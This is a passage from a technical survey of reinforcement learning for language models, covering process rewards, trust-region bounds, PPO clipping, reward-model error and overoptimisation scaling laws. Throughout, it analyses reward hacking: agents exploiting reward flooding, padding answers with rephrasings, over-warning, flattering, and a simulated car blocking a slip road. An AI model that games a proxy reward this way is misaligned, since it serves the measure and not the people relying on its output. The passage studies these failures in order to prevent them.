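where $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. Raising the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 earns nearly 0.10 in a very short segment and 0.04 in a long one. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 in a long segment earns −0.045. They call the deduction a "reasoning tax". It is a length penalty that grows with the chance of already having the answer. Compared with GRPO, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 2.6 to 3.8 points for three models, and answers were 23 to 32% shorter. The method also redistributes credit between tokens, so the tax may not account for the whole gain.

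A fixed bonus can become harmful late in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with process rewards. After 30 updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often never committed to a result. Reducing the bonus to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone, so the change mainly avoided the harm.

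### Process advantage verifiers

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use another policy's advantage as the bonus. They call this other policy the prover, $\mu$, and weight each step by

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a).$$

A step has a positive bonus if it makes the prover more likely to reach the correct answer. A process advantage verifier is a model trained to predict this bonus.

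The method works because it credits each step with only its own bonus. If the bonuses were added to the reward instead, they would only multiply the outcome reward by $1+\alpha$, because the prover's advantages along a solution add up to the final result minus the prover's initial chance of success. If the prover $\mu$ is the policy itself, the bonus doesn't change the direction of the exact update. If $\mu$ succeeds from every step or from none, its advantages are close to zero.

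Their theorem concerns one small natural-gradient step. It states that the improvement is at least proportional to the variance of $A^\mu$ over the policy's actions, adjusted for how well $A^\mu$ and $A^\pi$ agree. The published proof reverses a sign, and the bound can't hold in general. If $A^\pi$ is zero everywhere, the performance difference lemma implies that no update changes the return, but the bound promises a gain whenever $A^\mu$ varies. The covariance calculation gives the correct initial rate in each state:

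$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi(A^\pi) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(A^\pi, A^\mu).$$

The practical advice mostly still holds. A prover helps if it clearly separates the policy's actions and its advantages tend to agree with the policy's own. But variance in $A^\mu$ helps only through the covariance between $A^\mu$ and the policy's advantages, so a prover can't produce an immediate gain where all of the policy's actions are equally good.

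Setlur and colleagues recommend starting with best-of-$K$ provers, which satisfy this condition. Such a prover completes a solution $K$ times with the base policy and succeeds if any attempt does, so $Q^\mu = 1 - (1-Q^\pi)^K$. This rises with $Q^\pi$, so the covariance can't be negative as long as the base policy is the one being trained. With $K = 4$, the gap between steps with success rates of 1% and 3% grows from 2 to 7.5 percentage points, while the gap between 50% and 60% shrinks from 10 to 3.7. The bonus therefore gives more weight to decisions on hard problems, where the outcome alone provides little signal.

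In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the provers were ordinary fine-tuned models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Policies of both sizes reached test accuracy more than 7% higher than policies trained with outcome rewards alone, and they needed roughly a fifth to a sixth as much data to reach the same accuracy. The smaller prover worked best even for the larger policy, and the policies soon became stronger than the provers used to train them.

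These bonuses widen the gap because they add $\alpha A^\mu$ to an advantage that already targeted the correct answer. They improve learning because the extra term usually pushes the policy in a useful direction. Verifier errors widen the gap without this benefit, and they don't cancel over a solution. The best values of $\alpha$ were 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger one. At $\alpha = 5$, overestimating a step's progress by 0.1 adds 0.5 to its weight, half the value of a correct answer. When Setlur and colleagues replaced $A^\mu$ with $Q^\mu$, which gives a positive score to trivial steps, the policy learned to begin every solution by rephrasing the problem.

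### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the added terms as code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for small grid worlds where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The functions did not have to be potential-based, so they could change which policy was best.

One common fault was "reward flooding", in which a bonus recurs at every step. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per step for holding a key is worth up to 2, so an agent would earn more by keeping the key than by reaching a goal worth 1. One-time bonuses avoid flooding, though they can still change which route the agent prefers. The other common fault was misinterpreting the environment's data fields.

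The effect of the added reward on success varied widely. In one navigation task with lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without an added reward and 38.2% with a function the language model wrote in one attempt. In a task with a key and a door on a larger grid, the success rate rose from 2.3% without an added reward to 97.6% after the language model revised its function using results from short training runs. For that task, the choice of reward function caused far more variation than the random seed used in training.

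It is less clear that the revisions themselves caused the gain. Much of it also appeared when the prompt simply listed the common faults. When both versions received the same guidance, none of the six differences, across three language models and two tasks, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Keeping the best of four separate attempts was also competitive. All these methods measured success in the environment itself, and the sign of flooding was a high shaped reward combined with a low success rate. A chatbot's reward has no such independent measure of success, so the same check would need human judgements or a gold model.

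## Advantages measured on the old policy's states

A policy update can go wrong even if the reward model is perfect. By the performance difference lemma, the improvement from an old policy $\pi$ to a new policy $\pi'$ is the old policy's advantage averaged over the new policy's states and actions. But the training data contain only states that the old policy visited. Trust-region methods average over those states instead and limit how far the policy can move.

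### The surrogate objective

Write $d^\pi(s)$ for the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$. Replacing the new policy's states with the old policy's gives the surrogate objective:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\, a \sim \pi'}\left[ A^\pi(s,a) \right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^\pi}\left[ \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, A^\pi(s,a) \right].$$

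The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ puts it on the same scale as the return, and the ratio corrects only for the change in actions.

Suppose a model writes two-sentence answers and includes a warning in each sentence with probability 0.2. One warning is useful, but two are annoying, so the reward is 1 if exactly one sentence has a warning and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. Treat each sentence as an action, with $\gamma = 1$, so that $L$ is simply the sum of the average advantages at the two steps. If training raises the probability of a warning by $x$, then $L = 1.2x$, while the true improvement is $1.2x - 2x^2$:

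| New probability of a warning | Surrogate objective | True improvement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | +0.012 | +0.0118 | −0.0002 |
| 0.3 | +0.12 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | +0.36 | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| 0.8 | +0.72 | 0 | −0.72 |
| 1 | +0.96 | −0.32 | −1.28 |

In 80% of the old data, the first sentence has no warning, so adding one in the second sentence usually helps. Once the policy puts a warning in the first sentence 80% of the time, adding another in the second usually makes the answer worse. The surrogate objective still weights these two cases by their old proportions.

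### Why the error is second order

Let $g(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}[A^\pi(s,a)]$ be the average advantage of the new policy's actions in state $s$. Subtracting the surrogate objective from the performance difference lemma leaves

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) - L_\pi(\pi') = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s \left( d^{\pi'}(s) - d^\pi(s) \right) g(s).$$

If the two policies are the same, both factors are zero, because the states don't differ and the old policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions. For a small update, each factor grows in proportion to the change in the policy, so their product grows with the square of that change. Halving the step halves the surrogate objective but cuts the error to about a quarter. A sufficiently small step that raises $L$ therefore also raises the return, but "Trust Region Policy Optimization" notes that this doesn't tell us how small the step has to be.

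To find out, we can bound the two factors separately. Let $D(s)$ be the total variation between the two policies' action probabilities in state $s$. If no advantage is larger than $A_{\max}$ in size, then $|g(s)| \le 2D(s)A_{\max}$. The states differ because the policies choose different actions, and each difference carries over to later steps. Adding up these effects with discounting gives

$$\sum_s \left| d^{\pi'}(s) - d^\pi(s) \right| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}[D(s)].$$

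The error of the surrogate objective is therefore at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \max_s |g(s)|\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}[D(s)].$$

### Three lower bounds

Three well-known guarantees follow from this inequality. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration uses a mixture that follows a target policy $\bar\pi$ with probability $\alpha$ in each state and the old policy otherwise. Both factors are then proportional to $\alpha$. With $\bar\varepsilon = \max_s |\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\pi}[A^\pi(s,a)]|$, the bound, in the simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give, is

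$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{2\gamma\bar\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

Mixtures are awkward to use with neural networks. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) allows any new policy and redefines $\alpha$ as the largest total variation in any state:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017 for learning under safety limits, keeps the average over the old policy's states:

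$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{2\gamma \max_s |g(s)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}[D(s)].$$

We can estimate that average from the old data, but the maximum of $|g(s)|$ is still taken over states that may not be in the data. This penalty is also second order, because $g(s)$ shrinks as the step gets smaller.

If each update maximises $L$ minus TRPO's penalty, the return can never fall, because leaving the policy unchanged scores zero, but the steps would be tiny. The surrogate objective can't exceed $2\alpha A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the penalty is at least that large once $\alpha$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that threshold is about 0.005, so the bound can't guarantee improvement from any update that moves more than about half a percentage point of probability in some state.

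Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence, averaged over the old policy's states. Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026), in *FERPO*, point out that limiting the average doesn't bound the divergence in the worst state. A state that the old policy visits once in a million steps adds almost nothing to the average, even if the new policy behaves completely differently there.

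### Adding the reward error

These bounds hold for any reward, so with a learned reward they concern the surrogate return. To get a bound on the true return, apply TRPO's bound to $r̂$ and subtract the change in the return of $e$:

$$J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi) \ge \underbrace{L^{r̂}_\pi(\pi')}_{\text{surrogate advantage on old states}} - \underbrace{\frac{4\gamma \hat{A}_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2}_{\text{penalty for changed states}} - \underbrace{\left( J_e(\pi') - J_e(\pi) \right)}_{\text{change in the return of } e}.$$

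Here $L^{r̂}_\pi$ is the surrogate objective computed with surrogate advantages, and $\hat{A}_{\max}$ is the size of the largest surrogate advantage. We can estimate the surrogate objective from the old policy's data, but not the change in the return of $e$, because that change depends on unobserved reward errors and on states the new policy has not yet visited.

In the example with warnings, suppose the reward model also gives a score of 1 to answers with two warnings. The table shows the actual error from changed states instead of its worst-case bound:

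| Change in the probability of a warning | $L^{r̂}$ | Error from changed states | Change in the return of $e$ | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | +0.16 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.21 | +0.016 | −0.0001 | +0.0041 | +0.0118 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.13 | −0.06 |
| 0.6 to 0.61 | +0.008 | −0.0001 | +0.0121 | −0.0042 |

A step one-tenth as large divides the error from changed states by 100, but it divides the surrogate objective and the change in the return of $e$ by only about 10. Starting from 0.6, a smaller step therefore reduces the loss but never turns it into a gain. For small natural-gradient steps, the sign of the change in true return depends on the covariance between the true and surrogate advantages, which doesn't involve the step size.

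Many small steps can also add up to a large loss. If training starts at 0.2 and follows the surrogate reward, the true return rises from 0.32 to 0.5 and then falls to 0 as the model learns to put a warning in every sentence. A trust region doesn't prevent this because its centre moves with the policy. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy limits the total change.

### Bounds for long answers

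Language models usually train with $\gamma = 1$, which makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ infinite, so the bounds need to use the answer length $T$ instead. Melo and colleagues prove one version:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge L_\pi(\pi') - T\sqrt{\frac{(T-1)(2T-1)}{3}}\; A_{\max} \sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence per token. For 1,000 tokens, the constant in front of $A_{\max}\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}$ is about 816,000. At a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the penalty is about 8,160 times the largest advantage.

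Smaller steps don't help, because the penalty is only first order in the step size. This is because the proof replaces $|g(s)|$, which shrinks with the step, with the largest advantage, which doesn't. The surrogate objective can't exceed $\sqrt{2}\,T A_{\max}\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}$. At 1,000 tokens, the penalty is 577 times this limit, so the bound can't guarantee improvement at any step size. The same is true for all answers longer than two tokens.

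The method that Melo and colleagues built on this theory still worked well. It estimates how much each token's update would shift the policy and skips the tokens with the largest effects. With a learning rate five times higher than usual and batches a twelfth of the size, GRPO collapsed on mathematics problems, while their method skipped fewer than 8% of tokens and remained stable. On the MATH benchmark, it needed 30 times fewer sampled answers than GRPO with standard settings. The theorem can't explain this success, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

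Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give two bounds for answers whose reward is at most $\xi$ in size. One subtracts

$$2\xi\, T(T-1)\,\alpha^2$$

from the surrogate objective. In the two-sentence example this is $4x^2$, twice the actual error. At 1,000 tokens it is about two million times $\xi\alpha^2$. The other subtracts $4\xi\bar{D}$, where $\bar{D}$ is the expected total variation summed over the answer's tokens. This is often much smaller for long answers, but the surrogate objective can't exceed $2\xi\bar{D}$. The second bound can therefore limit how much an update loses, but it can't guarantee a gain.

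Tighter bounds haven't closed the gap so far. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider answers of 4,096 tokens with rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at every token. They calculate how far off the surrogate objective could be:

| Bound | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
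| KL applied to the whole preceding text | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| KL of the whole answer | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Total variation of the whole answer | $T$ | 4.1 |

The last row assumes that the total variation is at most 0.005 at each token and 0.05 over whole answers. They call the guarantee non-vacuous, but it covers only updates with a surrogate gain above 4.1, even though no reward exceeds 1. A total variation of 0.05 between the two answer distributions already limits the change in expected reward to at most 0.05.

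Li, Liu and colleagues propose discarding an entire answer if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. But the guarantee requires the divergence to stay within the threshold in every context the policy could reach, not just the sampled ones. They acknowledge that the rule has nothing to discard if this condition holds, and that the bound no longer applies if it fails. They recommend using the share of accepted answers as a diagnostic. In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule kept training stable at a threshold of 0.05, 500 times looser than the one in the table. The rule also favours short answers, because longer ones are more likely to exceed the threshold at some token.

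### What PPO clipping enforces

PPO limits each sampled token's probability ratio $\rho_t = \pi'(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ instead of the divergence. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \min\left( \rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-c, 1+c)\, \hat{A}_t \right) \right],$$

where $c$ is typically 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has a ratio above 1.2, or one with a negative advantage has a ratio below 0.8, that token stops contributing to the gradient. Clipping doesn't pull the ratio back into the range. Updates for other tokens can still move it further out, because all tokens share the same network.

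A ratio is also a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. Total variation is half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over the old policy's tokens, and clipping looks at only one sampled token. Qi and colleagues give two examples:

| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Within the clipping range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.808 | 0.19 | Yes |

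Clipping blocks further increases in the rare token's probability, which has risen by less than 0.01, but allows the common token's probability to fall by 0.19. The lost probability must have gone to other tokens, but the old policy samples those only 1% of the time, so clipping rarely applies to them.

Clipping can also fail when the data don't come from exactly the policy being trained. Developers often generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another, and small numerical differences can make the two programs compute different probabilities from the same weights. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. PPO doesn't clip high ratios when the advantage is negative, so the numerical error multiplies that token's contribution to the gradient by 900.

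Clipping doesn't reliably prevent collapse. When Melo and colleagues reused each batch of data two or five times in their aggressive set-up, training collapsed at the standard clipping setting of 0.2. Tighter clipping made training more stable but lowered performance.

Qi and colleagues' alternative, DPPO, uses an estimate of the divergence to decide when to block a token's update. The simplest version compares the sampled token's probabilities under the old and new policies and blocks further movement away from the old policy once they differ by more than a threshold. Qi and colleagues tested several methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close to this, while methods without a trust region collapsed.

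A small fraction of updates seems to cause the collapse. Starting from an unstable method, Qi and colleagues blocked only updates where the token had a negative advantage and its probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of updates, but blocking them stabilised training. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again.

DPPO still doesn't enforce a strict trust region, because it blocks a token's update only if the policy is already outside the region and the update would push it further away (*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, 2026). It also uses the same threshold at every position (*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), even though an earlier change affects more of the states that follow. In Melo and colleagues' proof, a change at the first of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 999, and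 a change at the last has a weight of zero.

### Correcting for later tokens

Another approach is to correct the surrogate objective itself. If the whole answer is one action, the only states are prompts from a fixed dataset, so there is no error from changed states. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, and

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t - 1 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\rho_t - 1) \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \rho_j.$$

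Take the probability ratio of an answer under the new and old policies, and subtract one. Multiplying this by the answer's reward and averaging over the old policy's answers gives the exact improvement. The ratio minus one can be written as a sum over tokens, where each term is that token's ratio minus one, times the product of the later tokens' ratios. The surrogate objective leaves out this product, which accounts for the new policy's different continuations.

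Using the full product removes the bias but makes the estimate extremely noisy. If every ratio is 1% above 1, the product over 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, and if every ratio is 1% below 1, it is about 0.00004. Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore keep only the next $N-1$ ratios. They prove that the penalty for the remaining bias is

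$$2\xi\,(T-N)(T-N+1)\,\alpha^2,$$

while their bound on the sampling noise grows exponentially with $N$.

They got the best results with $N = 4$. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was:

| Model | GRPO | DPPO | Multi-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 26.4% | 27.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.1% | 50.1% | 51.5% |

A plausible explanation for these gains is smoothing, which Yoon and colleagues also observed. Neighbouring tokens have most of their later ratios in common, so their weights vary together. The proportion of neighbouring tokens with weights on opposite sides of 1 fell from 20% to 10%. The smaller bias penalty probably doesn't explain the gains, because $N = 4$ lowers it by only 0.6% for a 1,000-token answer, and the experiments allowed answers of up to 8,000 or 16,000 tokens.

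With a learned reward, all of these corrections make training follow the surrogate return more accurately. Qi and colleagues trained two models against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and DPPO raised the learned reward faster and further than GRPO. One of the trained models also had a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, so its gains weren't confined to the reward model's scores. But a better estimate of the surrogate improvement doesn't correct the reward. In the example with warnings, an exact correction for the step from 0.6 to 0.7 would lower the predicted gain from 0.08 to 0.07, and the true return would still fall by 0.06.

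## From reward error on the data to error on the learner's states

Developers can measure the reward error $e$ only on data they already have, so even with an exact estimate of the surrogate improvement, they don't know how much the return of $e$ changes. A change of measure bounds the error on the learner's states in terms of the error on the data and how far the learner has moved from the data.

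### A bound from the error on the data

Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the data distribution, and let $w(s,a) = d^\pi(s,a)/\nu(s,a)$ be the weight that turns an average over the data into an average over the policy's own behaviour. The weight is finite only if the data cover everything the policy does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[ w\,|e| \right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\nu[w^2]} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^2]}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(d^\pi \| \nu)}.$$

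The χ² divergence is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the data, which equals the average of $w^2$ minus 1. $1+\chi^2$ is therefore the average of $w^2$, and it serves as a coverage coefficient. It is 1 if the policy behaves exactly like the data, and it grows as the policy concentrates on things the data rarely contain.

Suppose a policy spends all its time on behaviour that makes up 1% of the data. The weight is 100 there and 0 elsewhere, so $1+\chi^2 = 0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$. If the root-mean-square error on the data is 0.1, the bound on the policy's average error is $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$. The bound is exact if the error is 1 on that 1% and 0 elsewhere, because the root-mean-square error on the data is then 0.1 and the policy's average error is 1.

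If the data come from the reference policy, a similar argument bounds the change in the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\text{ref}}}[e] \le \mathrm{SD}_{\text{ref}}(e)\,\sqrt{\chi^2(d^\pi \| d^{\text{ref}})}.$$

The left side is $1-\gamma$ times the change in the return of $e$. In the earlier flattery example, the reward model overrates flattering answers by 1 point and training raises their share from 1% to 90%. The error's standard deviation before training is 0.0995 and χ² is 80, so the bound is 0.89, which is exactly how much the return of $e$ rose.

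The standard deviation can still overstate the danger, because it counts errors that cancel out of every advantage. For example, if a reward model scores every answer 5 points too high on half of the prompts, the error's standard deviation is 2.5, but every advantage is unchanged. By the performance difference lemma, we can replace $e$ in the bound with the reference policy's advantage gap. Because this gap averages to zero under that policy, the bound becomes the root-mean-square gap times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In this example the gap is zero everywhere, so the bound is also zero.

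The coverage coefficient grows quickly with answer length. If the changes at different tokens are independent, their coefficients multiply, so a coefficient of 1.01 per token becomes about 145 over 500 tokens.

### The version with KL divergence

Developers usually monitor KL divergence, which gives a smaller bound if large errors are rare enough. The condition is that the error is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Formally, with $m$ the average error on the data, there is a $\sigma$ such that for every $t$

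$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\left[\exp\left(t(e-m)\right)\right] \le \exp\left(t^2\sigma^2/2\right).$$

Aouad and colleagues give a short proof for gains in reward that works equally well for errors. It starts from the entropy inequality, which holds for any function $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(d^\pi \| \nu) + \log \mathbb{E}_\nu[\exp(f)].$$

Setting $f = t(e-m)$ and dividing by $t$ bounds the rise in average error by $\mathrm{KL}/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The best choice, $t = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, gives

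$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e] - m \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi \| \nu)}.$$

The KL bound can be much smaller than the χ² bound, as in best-of-N sampling. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a policy with a KL divergence of 5.9 from the base policy and a coverage coefficient of about 500. If the reward errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL bound is 0.34 and the χ² bound is 2.2.

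However, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation only if the error is close to normal. In the flattery example, the KL divergence is 3.82, and putting the standard deviation of 0.0995 into the formula gives 0.28, well below the actual rise of 0.89. The smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies the condition is 0.33, which gives a correct bound of 0.90. A developer who estimated $\sigma$ from the spread of errors on ordinary answers would badly underestimate the risk.

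### When KL divergence gives no protection

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $x$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the surrogate reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high surrogate return and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

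Their construction slightly raises the probability of extreme scores. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$, so the average error is 1.5. A new policy raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Errors above 1,000 average 1,500, so the average error rises by about 1.5, while the KL divergence is 0.013. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in a million adds the same 1.5, with a KL divergence below 0.00003. Higher thresholds give the same rise with even smaller KL divergence, so no positive limit on KL can rule it out.

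A limit on χ² restricts how much a policy can raise the average error, because this error has a finite variance of 0.75. By the bound above, any policy that raises the average error by 1.5 has a χ² of at least $1.5^2/0.75 = 3$. In the first example χ² is about 1,000, and in the second it is about 1,000,000.

The result carries over to language models because their environment is deterministic and the score depends only on the finished text, so every reweighting of the answers corresponds to some policy. If the true reward has light tails, the true return of these policies ends up no higher than that of the starting policy, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

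The outlook is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. With a KL penalty $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by

$$\exp(r̂/\beta) = \exp(r/\beta)\,\exp(e/\beta).$$

If $r$ and $e$ are independent under the reference policy, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $r$. The policy then achieves the same true return as one trained on the true reward with the same $\beta$, provided the exponential averages are finite. It follows that if the true reward has no upper limit, the true return grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero, as Kwa and colleagues state. Their printed proof assumes this conclusion in its last step, but deriving it from the factorisation avoids the circularity.

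Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker ones that sound sufficient are not. In one of their examples, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 where the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. The reward model is therefore right on average at every level of true reward. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from errors on middling answers, so selecting for ever higher scores never takes the average true reward past 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because a high score is slightly easier to reach from the top of the middling range.)

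Two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have been tested for heavy tails. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, though its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The tests also included a search for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these texts 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. These tests examine the tails of the reward model's score, not of its error, and a stronger search might find more extreme texts.

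If reward models have light tails, something else must explain why gold scores fall under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true reward are dependent, because the features that inflate a score also make the answer worse.

### The overoptimisation scaling law

Gao and colleagues fitted the first formulas for this rise and fall in their gold-model experiments of 2022. With $\delta$ the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score was

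$$\delta\,(b_1 - b_2\,\delta) \;\text{ for best-of-N}, \qquad \delta\,(b_1 - b_2 \log\delta) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning}.$$

The constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $\delta = b_1/(2b_2)$ and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near $\delta = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

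Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $N = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats of KL divergence. Its linear term has the same form as the $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ bound. If normal errors independent of a normal true reward were the only problem, a constant share $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(e))$ of every surrogate gain would be real, and the gold score would never fall. The second term therefore reflects something other than independent noise.

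Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Two findings count against KL divergence as a general measure of risk. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence, so its effect resembled early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this second result may depend on their training settings.

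Later work extended the law to other methods and to the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, measuring performance by GPT-4-judged win rates instead of gold scores. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

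Aouad and colleagues asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In their model, each answer has an independent, normally distributed reward, so comparisons carry no information about answers outside the data. The best achievable gain then grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ \mathrm{KL})},$$

and the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score at each size. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95 to 96% with noisy ones. Over that range the amount of data grows 500-fold, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth, because a line in $\log M$ fitted the smallest reward model almost equally well, and slightly better with noisy labels.

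### Correlated proxies

A scaling law describes past runs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a guarantee that allows for errors that depend on the true reward. It starts from the correlation, written $\rho$ here, between $r̂$ and the true reward under the reference policy, and calls $r̂$ a correlated proxy if $\rho > 0$. It defines reward hacking as the case where a policy optimised for $r̂$ has a lower true return than the reference policy.

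In one example, self-driving cars merge onto a motorway among human drivers. The true reward favours a short average journey time, and the surrogate is the average speed of all vehicles. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but a policy trained on the surrogate learned to stop a car permanently on the slip road, which kept the motorway moving fast and left the cars behind it stuck.

This definition allows the rewards to differ by any amount on behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows. An accurate reward model satisfies it. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error under the reference policy is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\varepsilon$. A small change to their last step raises this bound to $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$, so an error of 20% guarantees a correlation of at least 0.89 instead of 0.80.

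Let $z$ and $\hat{z}$ be the true and surrogate rewards, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_{r̂}$ be their averages under the new policy, so that each measures a gain per step in standard deviations. The theorem is

$$\Delta_r \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left( \Delta_{r̂} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(d^\pi \| d^{\text{ref}})} \right).$$

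The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to $\hat{z} - \rho z$ instead of $e$. Under the reference policy, this difference has mean 0 and variance $1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho^2 = 1-\rho^2$. Its average under the new policy is $\Delta_{r̂} - \rho\Delta_r$, which therefore can't exceed $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives the theorem.

After dropping the constants, a developer can maximise the average surrogate reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Here $\lambda$ is the surrogate's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so the penalty is larger when the correlation $\rho$ is lower.

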